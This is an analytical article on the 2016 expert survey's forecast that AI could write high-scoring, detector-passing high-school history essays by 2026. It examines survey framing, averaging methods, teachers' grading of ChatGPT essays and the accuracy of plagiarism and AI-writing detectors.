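# The 2016 expert forecast that AI would write high-school history essays by 2026, and whether it was met early

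## What the 2016 survey asked and where the date 2026 comes from

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks machine-learning researchers when AI will be able to do things it cannot yet do. It first ran in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023. The 2016 edition included 32 narrow tasks, or milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. One was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. The published forecast was a 50% chance that AI would be able to do this by about 2026. In November 2022, more than three years before 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can write a history essay on request.

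That suggests the milestone was met early, but confirming it takes some work because the survey question differed from the headline version and the date 2026 combines two sets of answers whose midpoints are 13 years apart.

Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran the survey for AI Impacts, a research project on the consequences of advanced AI, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong views on AI timelines would not be more likely than others to open it.

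Respondents were slightly more junior than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations, about 2,700 compared with 4,500. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but the citation gap seems larger than that. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a respondent expected AI to surpass humans at every task, so these differences probably had little effect on the survey's results.

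A bigger reason for caution is that the answers were quick guesses. The consent page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, gave a median time of 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire and included the instruction "just give us your current best guesses". The milestones came in the fifth of seven parts. The respondents knew machine learning well, but they were not chosen for the essay question based on their knowledge of text generation or of how teachers mark.

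### The essay question

The task was to write "an essay for a high-school history class" that "would receive high grades ...". The questionnaire gave one example question: "How did the whaling industry affect the industrial revolution?"

An essay therefore has to satisfy both conditions. The question does not specify the essay's length, the school year, what counts as a high grade, which plagiarism detector to use, or how often the system must succeed. Read very literally, one good essay out of fifty would be enough, though most people would presumably want a system that succeeds routinely. The word "would" means that no pupil has to hand the essay in, as long as it would do well if one did.

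Respondents forecast when the task would become feasible. The survey counted a task as feasible once at least one of the labs with the most resources could get it working within a year if it chose to. Respondents were instructed to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This is a looser test than a demonstration. If a lab demonstrates a working essay writer, the task was feasible by then at the latest, and perhaps much earlier. If every lab had been working on other problems, such as Go and poker, the task could have been feasible for years without a demonstration.

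Because of that looseness, outsiders can rarely tell what a lab could have done. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 follow-up survey that changed the test to "achieved and made public" to make it easier to judge whether a milestone had arrived. Anyone judging the 2016 forecast still has to use the older definition, under which a public demonstration proves feasibility but the lack of one proves very little.

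The forecast is worded differently in the abstract of the 2018 paper, where researchers "predict AI will outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years", with high-school essays, "by 2026", among the examples. A caption in the same paper goes further and describes each milestone in its timeline as AI matching or surpassing human experts or professionals.

The essay question set a grade as its standard, while several other milestones named a human to match: the laundry task used the median clothing-store employee, and the mathematics-contest task used the best human entrants. Good pupils often get high grades, so a system could meet the condition while writing no better than they do, and considerably worse than a professional historian. The forecast should therefore be scored against the question people answered, because the abstract's wording sets a higher standard.

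### Two ways of asking, two different dates

Each of the 352 respondents saw four of the 32 milestones, drawn at random. Each milestone would have averaged 44 forecasts if everyone had answered all four. The essay milestone got 42, so the 2026 date, often cited as what "AI experts" believed in 2016, is based on 42 people's forecasts.

Those 42 did not all answer the same question, either. The survey team split respondents into two halves. One half got the fixed-probabilities framing: in how many years will the task have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible? The other half got the fixed-years framing: how likely is the task to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years? (An appendix to the paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but the questionnaire and the published results both have 20.)

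The median answers appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team's fuller account of the results. Zhang and colleagues, who went back to the 2016 data, also give the spread of the individual answers, which for the essay looks like this:

| What people estimated | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed probabilities (20 people)** | | | | | |
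| Years until a 10% chance | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 2 | 7.8 | 15 | 26.2 | 30 |
| **Fixed years (22 people)** | | | | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 12% | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 40% | 50% | 85% | 100% |
| Chance within 50 years | 20% | 76% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Counting from the middle of 2016, the first group's median answer puts the even chance in 2023. The second group's puts it in 2036.

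Both framings ask for three points on one curve, which shows how a person's confidence rises as the years pass. A perfectly consistent person would draw the same curve under either framing, but the two groups among the 42 respondents gave very different answers. The fixed-years group gave a median chance of 25% that the essay would be feasible by the middle of 2026. For the other group, a straight line between its medians at 7 and 15 years reaches 65% at that date.

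Each group had about twenty people, so some of that gap could be due to chance in who was assigned to which group. Chance alone doesn't explain its direction, though. AI Impacts found that asking for the probability within a given number of years produced later forecasts for most of the tasks and occupations in the survey, and Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in 2019 when they asked about human-level AI. The size of the effect varies widely by task. For writing simple Python code, both groups' medians put the 50% chance at ten years. For beating the best Go players after training on no more games than a human plays, one group's median was 8.5 years and the other's was between 20 and 50.

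The framing effect was already familiar in the psychological literature on forecasting, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance there on which framing gives more accurate predictions. They therefore averaged over the two.

### How 42 answers became one year

The averaging took four steps.

First, each person's three answers became three points on a graph, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. Someone whose answers matched the fixed-probabilities medians would have points at 2 years and 10%, 7 years and 50%, and 15 years and 90%.

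Second, the team fitted a smooth curve, the cumulative gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Two numbers, a shape and a scale, determine the curve, and the team used least squares to find the pair that brought it closest to the points. Every gamma curve starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the view that a task may never become feasible, as Zhang and colleagues point out in connection with human-level AI. This hardly matters for the essay task, although one person gave it only a 20% chance within fifty years.

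Third, they averaged the curves. At each year they took the probability that each person's curve gave for that year, and computed the mean:

A(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₄₂(t)] / 42

Here F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the task is feasible within t years, and so on through the 42.

Fourth, they found where the averaged curve crosses 50%. For the essay, it crosses at 9.6 years, which is the start of 2026 when counted from May or June 2016.

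The paper lists the 9.6 years under the heading "median". AI Impacts explains in a note that the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged distribution. It is not the median of 42 individual dates, since 22 of the 42 respondents never gave a date for a 50% chance. The averaged distribution also need not match what any one respondent believed.

An invented example with two people shows how the date at which an average forecast reaches 50% can differ from each person's own 50% date and from the midpoint between them. Suppose both people have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma curve. The first person reaches 50% at 7 years, and so gives the task a 1 − 2^(−t/7) chance of being feasible within t years. The second reaches 50% at 20 years, and so gives it a 1 − 2^(−t/20) chance. The average of the two curves reaches 50% at about 11.3 years, when the first person is at 67% and the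 second at 32%. By the midpoint, 13.5 years, the average has already reached about 56%. The average crosses 50% before the midpoint because the person with the earlier date has the steeper curve.

Something similar happened with the real answers. The 22 people in the fixed-years group gave an average chance of 36% at ten years, well above their median of 25% because a few of them were very confident. The combined curve is just above 50% at ten years, so the other 20 people must have averaged about two thirds. The early 2026 date therefore comes from averaging a fairly confident group with a fairly doubtful one. If the team had asked everyone the fixed-years question, the published date would have been a good deal later, and if they had used only the other framing, it would have been some years earlier.

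The method of averaging matters less than the framing, at least for the 50% date. Zhang and colleagues prefer to draw a single curve from the median shape and median scale of the respondents' curves. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts, and it gives less weight to outliers. Applied to the 2016 essay answers, it moves the 50% date only from 2026.0 to 2025.3, but it narrows the spread. The original averaged curve gives a 25% chance by early 2020 and a 75% chance by early 2038, a span of 18 years. The alternative curve covers the same range of probabilities between early 2022 and the middle of 2029. Much of the apparent uncertainty in the published forecast is disagreement between respondents, which the alternative method largely removes.

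The 2019 survey, which asked a later set of researchers about a harder task, also gave a date of about 2026. It asked when AI would write a ten-page essay for a college class, and when this would be publicly achieved rather than when it would be feasible. Averaged with the original method, the responses gave a 50% chance by 2026.3. Because three years had passed, the expected wait was about six and a half years, down from almost ten.

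### What a 50% date commits a forecaster to

An even chance by the start of 2026 means the forecaster thinks the essay is as likely to become feasible before that point as after it, not that it will become feasible in any particular year. The averaged curve rises by about four percentage points a year between 2020 and 2026, and more slowly after that, so the chance of it happening during 2026 itself is a few percent at most.

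An early arrival therefore does not refute the forecast, and a late one would not have either, because a forecaster who gives even chances expects the event to come early half the time. The rest of the curve is more informative. The 42 respondents as a group put 25% on arrival before early 2020 and another 25% on arrival between then and early 2026, so they treated the early 2020s as quite an ordinary possibility. An AI that could write the essays in 2017, or the lack of one in 2045, would have been stronger evidence against the forecast.

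But the average hides a difference between the two groups' forecasts. By its median answers, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 90% chance that AI could write the essay by mid-2031, so its forecast would have looked wrong if AI still couldn't do it by then. The fixed-years group gave a 75% chance that the essay would not be feasible even by mid-2026, so an early arrival is a real miss for that group.

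## Would the essay receive high grades?

In ChatGPT's first months, teachers gave its history answers anything from "below average" to a low A. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the answers, but much of it comes from differences in what the model had to write, who marked it and on what scale. Anyone judging the forecast should decide which task, markers and scale to use before seeing the marks, because someone who decides afterwards can reach almost any verdict.

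### Setting the standard

In England, pupils take exams called GCSEs at about 16, graded from 9 (highest) to 1. A 5 is a "strong pass", and a 7 is about equal to an A under the older letter grades. In the United States, Advanced Placement (AP) exams test high-school pupils on university-level material and are scored from 5 (highest) to 1. "High grades" means more than a pass, but not necessarily the best essay in the class. An A, a GCSE 7 or an AP 5 seems a fair reading, and some people would accept an AP 4.

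Human raters give an essay exactly the same score only about half the time, according to FutureEd, an education think tank, so one teacher's mark for one essay is weak evidence either way. Software can mark thousands of essays but is a poor substitute for human raters. In a study that FutureEd describes, ChatGPT came within one point of the human score, on a six-point scale, for 76% of 493 history essays. In another study, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays. Their average marks were usually higher than the human ones, in one case by 40 marks out of 100, as Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* reports. Using a model to mark its own work is worse still. *Can I Do Better Than AI*, which compares medical students' work with ChatGPT's, reports a score of 85% for the AI essay, but ChatGPT gave that score itself.

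The grade may also depend on whether the marker knows that a machine wrote the essay, since a teacher who knows may look harder for faults or be impressed enough to overlook them. A better test mixes unlabelled AI essays with pupils' work, though some teachers will still guess which are which. UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers* describes an experiment in which high-school teachers saw pairs of essays, one by a student and one by ChatGPT. They identified the AI essay about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

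The answer also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model earns an A on one essay in three. Given five attempts, the chance that at least one of them earns an A is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. The model would probably succeed if its best essay of five counted, but not if only its first did. Prompting raises a similar problem, because a user who tells the model which events to cover has done part of the pupil's work.

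The survey's test of feasibility allows a lab up to a year of work. In that time the lab could write long instructions, have the model produce several drafts and train a second model to choose among them. All of this would count as part of the system, as long as nobody supplied the history or chose the best draft by hand. Most of the tests below gave a short prompt to a general-purpose chatbot, so they probably understate what a lab could have done.

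The last choice is whether the essay needs sources. A question about whaling and the industrial revolution could come from an exam, where pupils write from memory, or from a take-home assignment with footnotes. The survey question doesn't mention references, which favours the exam reading. But it does mention plagiarism detectors, which schools mostly use on work done at home, and teachers often want references in that work. If references are required, a system that invents them could fail even if it would do well in an exam.

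### The first marks for history

In the week after ChatGPT's release, journalists gave it five questions from that year's GCSE history papers, set by the exam board AQA. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT aces UK GCSE History exams to astound teachers and create dilemmas*, reprinted the results a month later. The date comes from EdCentral, an education news site that carried the opening of the same article, in which ChatGPT's release was "last week". Simon Beale, who teaches history and politics at a London school, marked the answers:

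| Question | Marks | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Did the League of Nations fail mainly because of its organisation? | 10–12 out of 16 | Weak links between factors; too little specific knowledge |
| How did events in Abyssinia affect the League? | 5–6 out of 8 | Irrelevant passages; key terms missing |
| Why were the Provisions of Oxford and the Parliament of 1265 significant? | 5–6 out of 8 | A factual error; no mention of Simon de Montfort |
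| How were the Peasants' Revolt and the American Revolution similar? | 5–6 out of 8 | Basic analysis; too little factual detail |
| How did the Nazi–Soviet Pact lead to war? | 3–4 out of 8 | A list of points, with no clear link to the cause of the war |

The marks add up to between 28 and 34 out of 48, or 58% to 71%. The article converts this to a grade 7, a low A. Many American teachers reserve an A for 90% and above, and on their scale the same marks would be a low C at best. The GCSE conversion is the better guide because it allows for the difficulty of the papers, but it is rough, since a real GCSE grade depends on complete papers. Also, only the 16-mark question called for anything like an essay.

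Beale was less impressed than the grade suggests. He found the vocabulary more developed than an average pupil's but the answers patchy and "hollow", and he would have been suspicious if a pupil had handed them in. ChatGPT also claimed that Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had never belonged to the League, when all three had. In its Abyssinia answer, it wrote that Eritrea had called for tougher action against Italy, a mistake the published comments don't mention. Eritrea was then an Italian colony, and Italian troops invaded Ethiopia from it. Fluent prose may make errors like this one harder for a marker to notice.

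A commenter on Rethink Priorities' blog post *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) also tried the survey's own example. The commenter told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, that it was the highest-scoring student in a high-school history class, and asked for its best 1,200 words on whaling and the industrial revolution. A friend who teaches history gave the essay 5 out of 9 on the GCSE scale, which is a respectable pass but not a high mark, and two grades below Beale's. The commenter added that a single essay could not show that GPT-3.5 was incapable of better.

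The same discussion includes a much lower result, from a high-school teacher who judged two ChatGPT history essays "below average, scoring a 9/20 or lower". The quotation comes without the essay questions, prompts or mark scheme, so it is hard to know why the essays lost marks. It may come from The Tides of History (2023), a blog by a secondary-school social studies teacher who tested AI-written content that January, but the match is uncertain.

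Harker Aquila's *How Smart is ChatGPT?* (2023), from the student newspaper of a Californian private school, is sometimes cited as a success. The students entered one free-response question from a past AP US History exam, about relations between American Indians and the United States, and the history teacher James Tate gave the answer a "Pass". The only other option was "Fail", so the result can't show that the answer deserved a high grade. The answer offers "one specific historical change", which suggests that the question called for a short answer, not an essay. Tate found the content largely correct but the order odd, because ChatGPT presented the 1795 signing of the Treaty of Greenville as a change in relations, when the treaty only recorded one. He said the word "artificial" came to mind, though it might not have if he hadn't known that an AI wrote the answer.

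Four teachers marked nine pieces of writing altogether. The one high grade came from a set of mostly short exam answers, and none of the three full essays came close to an A. At its release, ChatGPT could produce passable school history from a short prompt, but these marks don't show that it could reliably earn high grades.

### Larger tests

A few months before ChatGPT was released, Lauralyn Taylor, a Detroit English teacher of 21 years, tried GPT-3, the previous generation of OpenAI's language models, for Education Week (2022). She was unimpressed. She found that the content was often generic and that the writing lacked most of the skills she looks for in student work.

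Michael Horn and Daniel Curtis tested ChatGPT more systematically in Education Next's *To Teach Better Writing, Don't Ban Artificial Intelligence. Instead, Embrace it*. They took 27 prompts from a published curriculum, with one persuasive, one expository and one narrative prompt for each school year from grade 4 to grade 12 (ages 9 to 18). They asked ChatGPT to answer in the voice of a student of the relevant year, left its output unedited and paid a grading service to have people mark the essays using Tennessee's state rubrics. Every essay passed, and in the upper grades ChatGPT was "a solid B or C student".

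The graders scored focus and organisation, development of ideas, language, and conventions such as grammar. ChatGPT met or exceeded the standard for language and conventions in all 27 essays. It was weakest at developing ideas, because it sometimes gave no evidence for a claim or made a false one. Its five lowest grades, all D+, came on prompts that required it to show an understanding of longer literary works.

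The sample essays with scores are about fish stocks and Shakespeare, so the results apply only loosely to history. They probably overstate how well ChatGPT would do there, because two of the four scoring categories reward good prose. An eighth-grade essay on *A Midsummer Night's Dream* scored 75% on three categories and 50% on ideas, for an overall 69%. Without the two prose categories it would have scored about 63%, and a history teacher marking mainly for argument and evidence might give a score closer to that. However, the prompt asked for eighth-grade work, so the score may understate what the model can do.

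Essays in other subjects were judged very differently. EdCentral reported that English teachers at Alleyn's School in London gave a ChatGPT essay an A*, the top grade. A philosophy teacher in Amiens thought poorly of ChatGPT's answer to a French school exam question, according to Mein-MMO's *A teacher corrects a thesis paper from ChatGPT*. We can learn little from the contrast because each case involved only one essay.

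Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* by asking a large number of teachers to rate argumentative essays by students and by ChatGPT. The teachers rated ChatGPT's essays higher. This is much better evidence than one friend's opinion of one essay, but it doesn't directly show that an AI's history essay would receive high grades. Beating the students in a sample earns a high grade only if those students were already doing well, and general argumentative essays don't require the dates, names and causes that Beale repeatedly found missing.

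*Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence. A Pragmatic Guide for Educators* describes a blind test at the University of Reading. Researchers mixed ChatGPT's exam answers with those of real students, and the markers gave them grades as high as the students' or higher. The markers almost never flagged the answers as suspicious. University markers presumably expect more than high-school teachers do, so low expectations can't easily explain the grades.

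For history itself, the most useful numbers from this period are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives results for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5. The company ran both through simulated exams, including two AP history papers. The brackets show where each score would place the model among human candidates, in percentiles:

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, text only | GPT-4 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
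| AP US History | 4 (74th–89th) | 4 (74th–89th) | 5 (89th–100th) |
| AP World History | 4 (65th–87th) | 4 (65th–87th) | 4 (65th–87th) |
| AP English Language | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| GRE Writing (for graduate-school applicants) | 4 out of 6 (54th) | 4 out of 6 (54th) | 4 out of 6 (54th) |

One or two qualified outside contractors marked each essay. The models had seen a minority of the exam questions in training, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

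The answer depends on whether a 4 counts as a high grade or only a 5 does. GPT-3.5 already earned a 4 in both history subjects. GPT-4 earned a 5 in one of the two, and only when it could see the images in the questions.

These scores are for whole exams, however, which combine essays with multiple-choice questions. A model that knows many facts can do well enough on multiple choice to make up for mediocre essays. This may have happened here, since the lower half of the table shows that both models did badly in AP English and scored about average on the GRE writing test, which consists entirely of essays. GRE candidates are mostly university students and graduates, so an average score there might still be good in a high school. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and Herbold and colleagues argue that benchmarks from a model's owner lack scientific rigour.

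However, OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for these exams, and a year of work on history essays would surely have improved on its results. A lab with GPT-4 could therefore probably have built a system that regularly earned high grades for high-school history essays.

### What teachers found wrong in later essays

Invented sources were the most damaging fault, and history teachers found them often. In *Against Tasks and Hallucinations*, Hodges (2025) describes having students in a university course on LGBTQ history critique ChatGPT's essays in 2023 and 2024. One essay quoted James Baldwin on how "the LGBTQ community found strength in unity", with a page reference. A student checked the source and found that the quotation was fake, and another pointed out that Baldwin had died long before "LGBTQ" was in use. A different essay cited page 102 of a film. Another cited a real book by the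 historian Lillian Faderman, so a teacher who only checked that the book existed would have missed that the cited page had nothing on the subject and that the quoted phrase was nowhere in the book.

Most of these faults would not arise in an exam answer without references. In a research essay, they could lose a student far more than a few marks, since many teachers treat a made-up quotation as misconduct. Hodges judged that ChatGPT's essays as of 2024 were grammatical but "conceptually vague", and often good enough to pass. One student thought they read like the work of someone who knew how to write a history essay but hadn't done the research.

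The article appeared in August 2025, but some of its examples come from older technology. One student used a version of ChatGPT that reported a training cutoff of January 2022 and could not look anything up. Models with web search invent fewer references, according to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*. In the medical comparison, *Can I Do Better Than AI*, the later model GPT-4o wrote a 3,260-word review in which all 42 references were correct. It needed twelve separate prompts to produce a review of that length, and parts of the review still lacked depth.

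That lack of depth has been harder to fix. The Historical Association's *Using Large Learning Models in the History Classroom* describes master's students who criticised weekly answers from Google's chatbot and similar tools, and found omissions and moralising as well as inaccuracies. The Panorama's *Crushed by AI, Reborn Teaching with New Purpose* (2025) describes a university teacher of American history who at first thought some papers "solid", if flat, though they later looked like AI work. These are university standards. In a high school, an accurate essay that answers the question but is a little flat will often get an A, though a demanding teacher might give it a B for lacking a real argument.

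Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* reports that the head of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, has told the government he is particularly anxious about AI cheating in history and English A-levels, the exams that pupils take at 18, because they include extended coursework. Pupils have little reason to hand in AI-written coursework unless they expect it to get good marks.

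## Would the essay pass plagiarism detectors?

To meet the forecast, an essay must "pass plagiarism detectors" as well as get good marks. In 2016 that meant text-matching software, which looks for passages copied from existing documents. Since 2023 many schools have also had AI-writing detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote the text. AI essays usually get past text-matching software, but the best AI-writing detectors now catch nearly everything a chatbot writes from a plain prompt. Whether AI essays pass therefore depends on whether "plagiarism detectors" includes AI-writing detectors.

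### How text-matching software works

Text-matching software compares an essay with a large database and highlights strings of words that appear in both. Turnitin, which makes one of the most widely used programs, checks each essay against billions of web pages, thousands of journals and other publications, and previously submitted student papers. The program then reports a similarity score, the percentage of the essay that matches something in the database. A 1,000-word essay with 120 words of matching text would score 12%.

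Turnitin stresses that its similarity score is not a plagiarism score. A well-referenced essay can score high because the software also highlights correctly cited quotations, bibliographies and common phrases. There is no official pass mark, so a teacher has to judge the matches. An essay presumably "passes" if the software finds nothing that would worry the teacher.

Newly generated prose usually scores low on plagiarism detectors because a language model doesn't normally copy passages from other documents. It produces a word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a range of likely continuations. If there were just two equally good choices for each word, a 20-word passage could come out in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and few if any would already be in a detector's database. The main exceptions are passages with more or less fixed wording, such as definitions and famous quotations.

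In *Will ChatGPT get you caught?*, Khalil and Er (2023) tested 500-word essays on 50 topics, written by ChatGPT soon after it came out. They ran 25 through Turnitin and 25 through iThenticate, a sister product. Forty of the 50 had similarity scores of 20% or less, which Khalil and Er treat as acceptable, and 29 scored below 10%. The average was 13.72% on Turnitin and 8.76% on iThenticate. The two products use the same engine, so the difference probably comes from the topics.

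An essay on the laws of physics, which mostly listed textbook definitions, had the highest score, 64%. Essays on topics that called for interpretation, such as leadership or what makes a good teacher, scored lowest. A question about how whaling affected the industrial revolution is more like these topics, so an AI answer should normally score low. However, none of the 50 topics was a typical school history question.

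*Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues, 2023) describes two other experiments. In one, a plagiarism checker rated nearly all of 50 scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT as completely original. In the other, text-matching software found a great deal of overlap, but ChatGPT had been paraphrasing existing abstracts rather than answering an essay question.

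### How AI-writing detectors work

An AI-writing detector doesn't need to find a source. It looks for statistical patterns that are more common in machine-written text than in human writing. The simplest measure is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the words of a text easy to predict. If the model gives the n words probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

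perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every word had a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. A second measure, burstiness, is how much the writing varies, for example in sentence length, and it tends to be higher in human writing.

Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the detector GPTZero relies on these two measures, while its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. Turnitin's detector is also a classifier. Turnitin's white paper (2024) explains that the software scores overlapping stretches of a few hundred words from 0 (very unlikely to be AI) to 1, then combines these scores into one for each sentence. If more than 20% of the sentences score above a set threshold, it labels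 the whole document as AI-generated.

An AI-writing detector's result is much harder to check than a text match. When text-matching software finds copying, the teacher can compare the essay with its source. An AI-writing detector only estimates whether AI wrote the essay, so a wrongly accused pupil has no evidence to dispute.

Turnitin switched on its AI detector on 4 April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. According to Turnitin (2023), the detector became available to more than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators, many of whom already used the company's text-matching software. According to Hodges, it later checked over 200 million papers and flagged 11% of them as at least one-fifth AI-generated.

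### Which detectors did the question mean?

The survey team had no reason to distinguish between copying and machine authorship in 2016, because schools' software could detect only copying. Turnitin started working on AI text detection only about two years before ChatGPT's release.

On a narrow reading, the condition refers to the plagiarism detectors of 2016, because those were the ones the 42 respondents knew, and a forecast should be read as the people who made it understood it. On this reading, the condition also has an obvious purpose, which is to rule out copying. In 2016 the easiest way for a machine to produce an A-grade essay would have been to find one online and change a few words.

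Two other milestones on AI Impacts' list also support the narrow reading. One requires a recording that an expert listener can't distinguish from a voice actor's, and the other requires a song that experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new one by Taylor Swift. The team could have used similar wording if it had wanted an essay that nobody could distinguish from a pupil's.

On a broad reading, the condition covers whatever a school uses to catch work that isn't the pupil's own. People who forecast that something will pass a test often mean the version in use at the time of the test. Someone who predicted in 2016 that a car would pass its safety inspection in 2026 would presumably have meant the 2026 inspection. Schools use plagiarism detectors so that pupils don't get credit for work they didn't do, so an essay that a school rejects as machine-written hasn't passed in any useful sense.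 Some people also now use the word "plagiarism" for machine-written work. Khalil and Er describe ChatGPT's essays as plagiarised when a chatbot recognises them as its own, even if they match no existing text.

Suppose an AI writes an original essay on whaling. It gets a similarity score of 4%, all from stock phrases, but an AI-writing detector flags it as machine-written. The essay passes on the narrow reading and fails on the broad one. If a pupil wrote an essay without help and got the same two results, it would also fail on the broad reading, even though the pupil copied nothing. This shows how far the broad reading has moved from plagiarism as most people understood it in 2016, though it doesn't refute that reading, since any test makes mistakes.

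The later surveys don't settle whether the essay would pass plagiarism detectors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 2023 edition kept all 32 tasks, with minor edits, whether or not the team thought AI could already do them. So the essay's inclusion doesn't show that the team thought AI-writing detectors kept AI from completing the task.

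The narrow reading seems better for scoring the forecast, and ChatGPT's essays generally passed under it from the start. The broad reading is closer to what a teacher would want to know today, but whether the essays pass under it has changed as the detectors have changed.

### The detectors of 2023

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced a tool that, in the company's own tests, caught only 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch, because of its low accuracy.

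That spring, Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 detectors on 54 documents, including 18 unedited ChatGPT texts. On average, the detectors missed about 20% of those 18, ranging from none for Turnitin's detector to all 18 for Content at Scale. With only 18 texts, a detector that misses 15% of AI writing would still have about a 5% chance of catching every one.

The detectors also wrongly flagged, on average, 2.4% of the texts people had written in English and 11.1% of those people had written in another language and then machine-translated. GPTZero had the most false alarms, flagging nine of the 18 human texts, while eight of the 14 tools flagged none.

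Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, gave seven detectors 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the eighth-graders'. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the others, meaning their words were easier to predict. This suggests that detectors flag people writing in a second language because they often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler grammar.

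Most of the detectors in that experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the results may not apply to later detectors. Turnitin reports that its second detector, introduced in December 2023, wrongly flagged 0.86% of essays by English learners and 0.87% of those by native speakers. The company was testing its own product, but it used about 9,000 essays, far more than Liang and colleagues had.

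### The detectors of 2025 and 2026

Independent tests now give much better results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews and novel extracts, and passages of similar content and length written by four language models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI ran a smaller test with the detectors available in June 2026 and newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It used passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

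The table shows Epoch AI's results for plainly prompted text and the earlier study's results for news articles, which averaged about 460 words. The ranges cover the four models.

| Detector | Human news flagged (2025) | AI news missed (2025) | Human passages flagged (2026) | AI passages missed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% | 0–0.3% | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| GPTZero | 1.0% | 0–1.7% | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
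| Originality.ai | 0.3% | 0–1.0% | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |

Short texts were harder to classify. GPTZero missed 7% of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Pangram missed 2%. Jabarian and Imas also tried a free, open-source detector, which wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre. A school's results would therefore depend heavily on which detector it uses.

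The 2025 figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to whatever worked best on the passages they were testing. Accounts of the study also give different numbers. Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, puts Pangram's miss rate at 2% to 4%. Neither test included school essays, and pupils who have learned a standard essay structure may write more predictably than novelists and bloggers.

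Even so, a good detector will probably catch a history essay that someone gets from a current chatbot and hands in unchanged. These results don't rule out the milestone even on the broad reading, because detectors miss more AI text when someone has deliberately disguised it, and the survey's feasibility test would give a lab up to a year to work on the problem.

### What a 1% error rate means for a school

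Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, says in THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) that the detector's false-positive rate is below 1% for documents it rates as more than 20% AI-written. She adds that each false positive affects "a real student who may have put real effort into their original work".

If a school receives 1,000 honest essays and its detector has a 1% false-positive rate, about ten pupils would face a false accusation. If the errors are independent, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000. Turnitin's second detector wrongly flagged 0.51% of 719,877 student papers from before 2019, which would mean about five false accusations per 1,000 essays. The rate that Liang and colleagues found for eighth-graders would mean 52.

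How far a teacher should trust a flag depends on how many pupils are cheating. If the school also receives 100 AI essays and the detector catches 99, 10 of the 109 flags (about 9%) are mistakes. If it receives only 10 AI essays and the detector catches them all, half of the 20 flags are mistakes.

A school that finds ten false accusations too many can require a higher score before it acts, which protects honest pupils but lets more AI essays through. On the broad reading, whether an AI essay passes therefore depends partly on how cautious the school is, which is unrelated to how well the AI writes.

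### How the condition can get harder to meet

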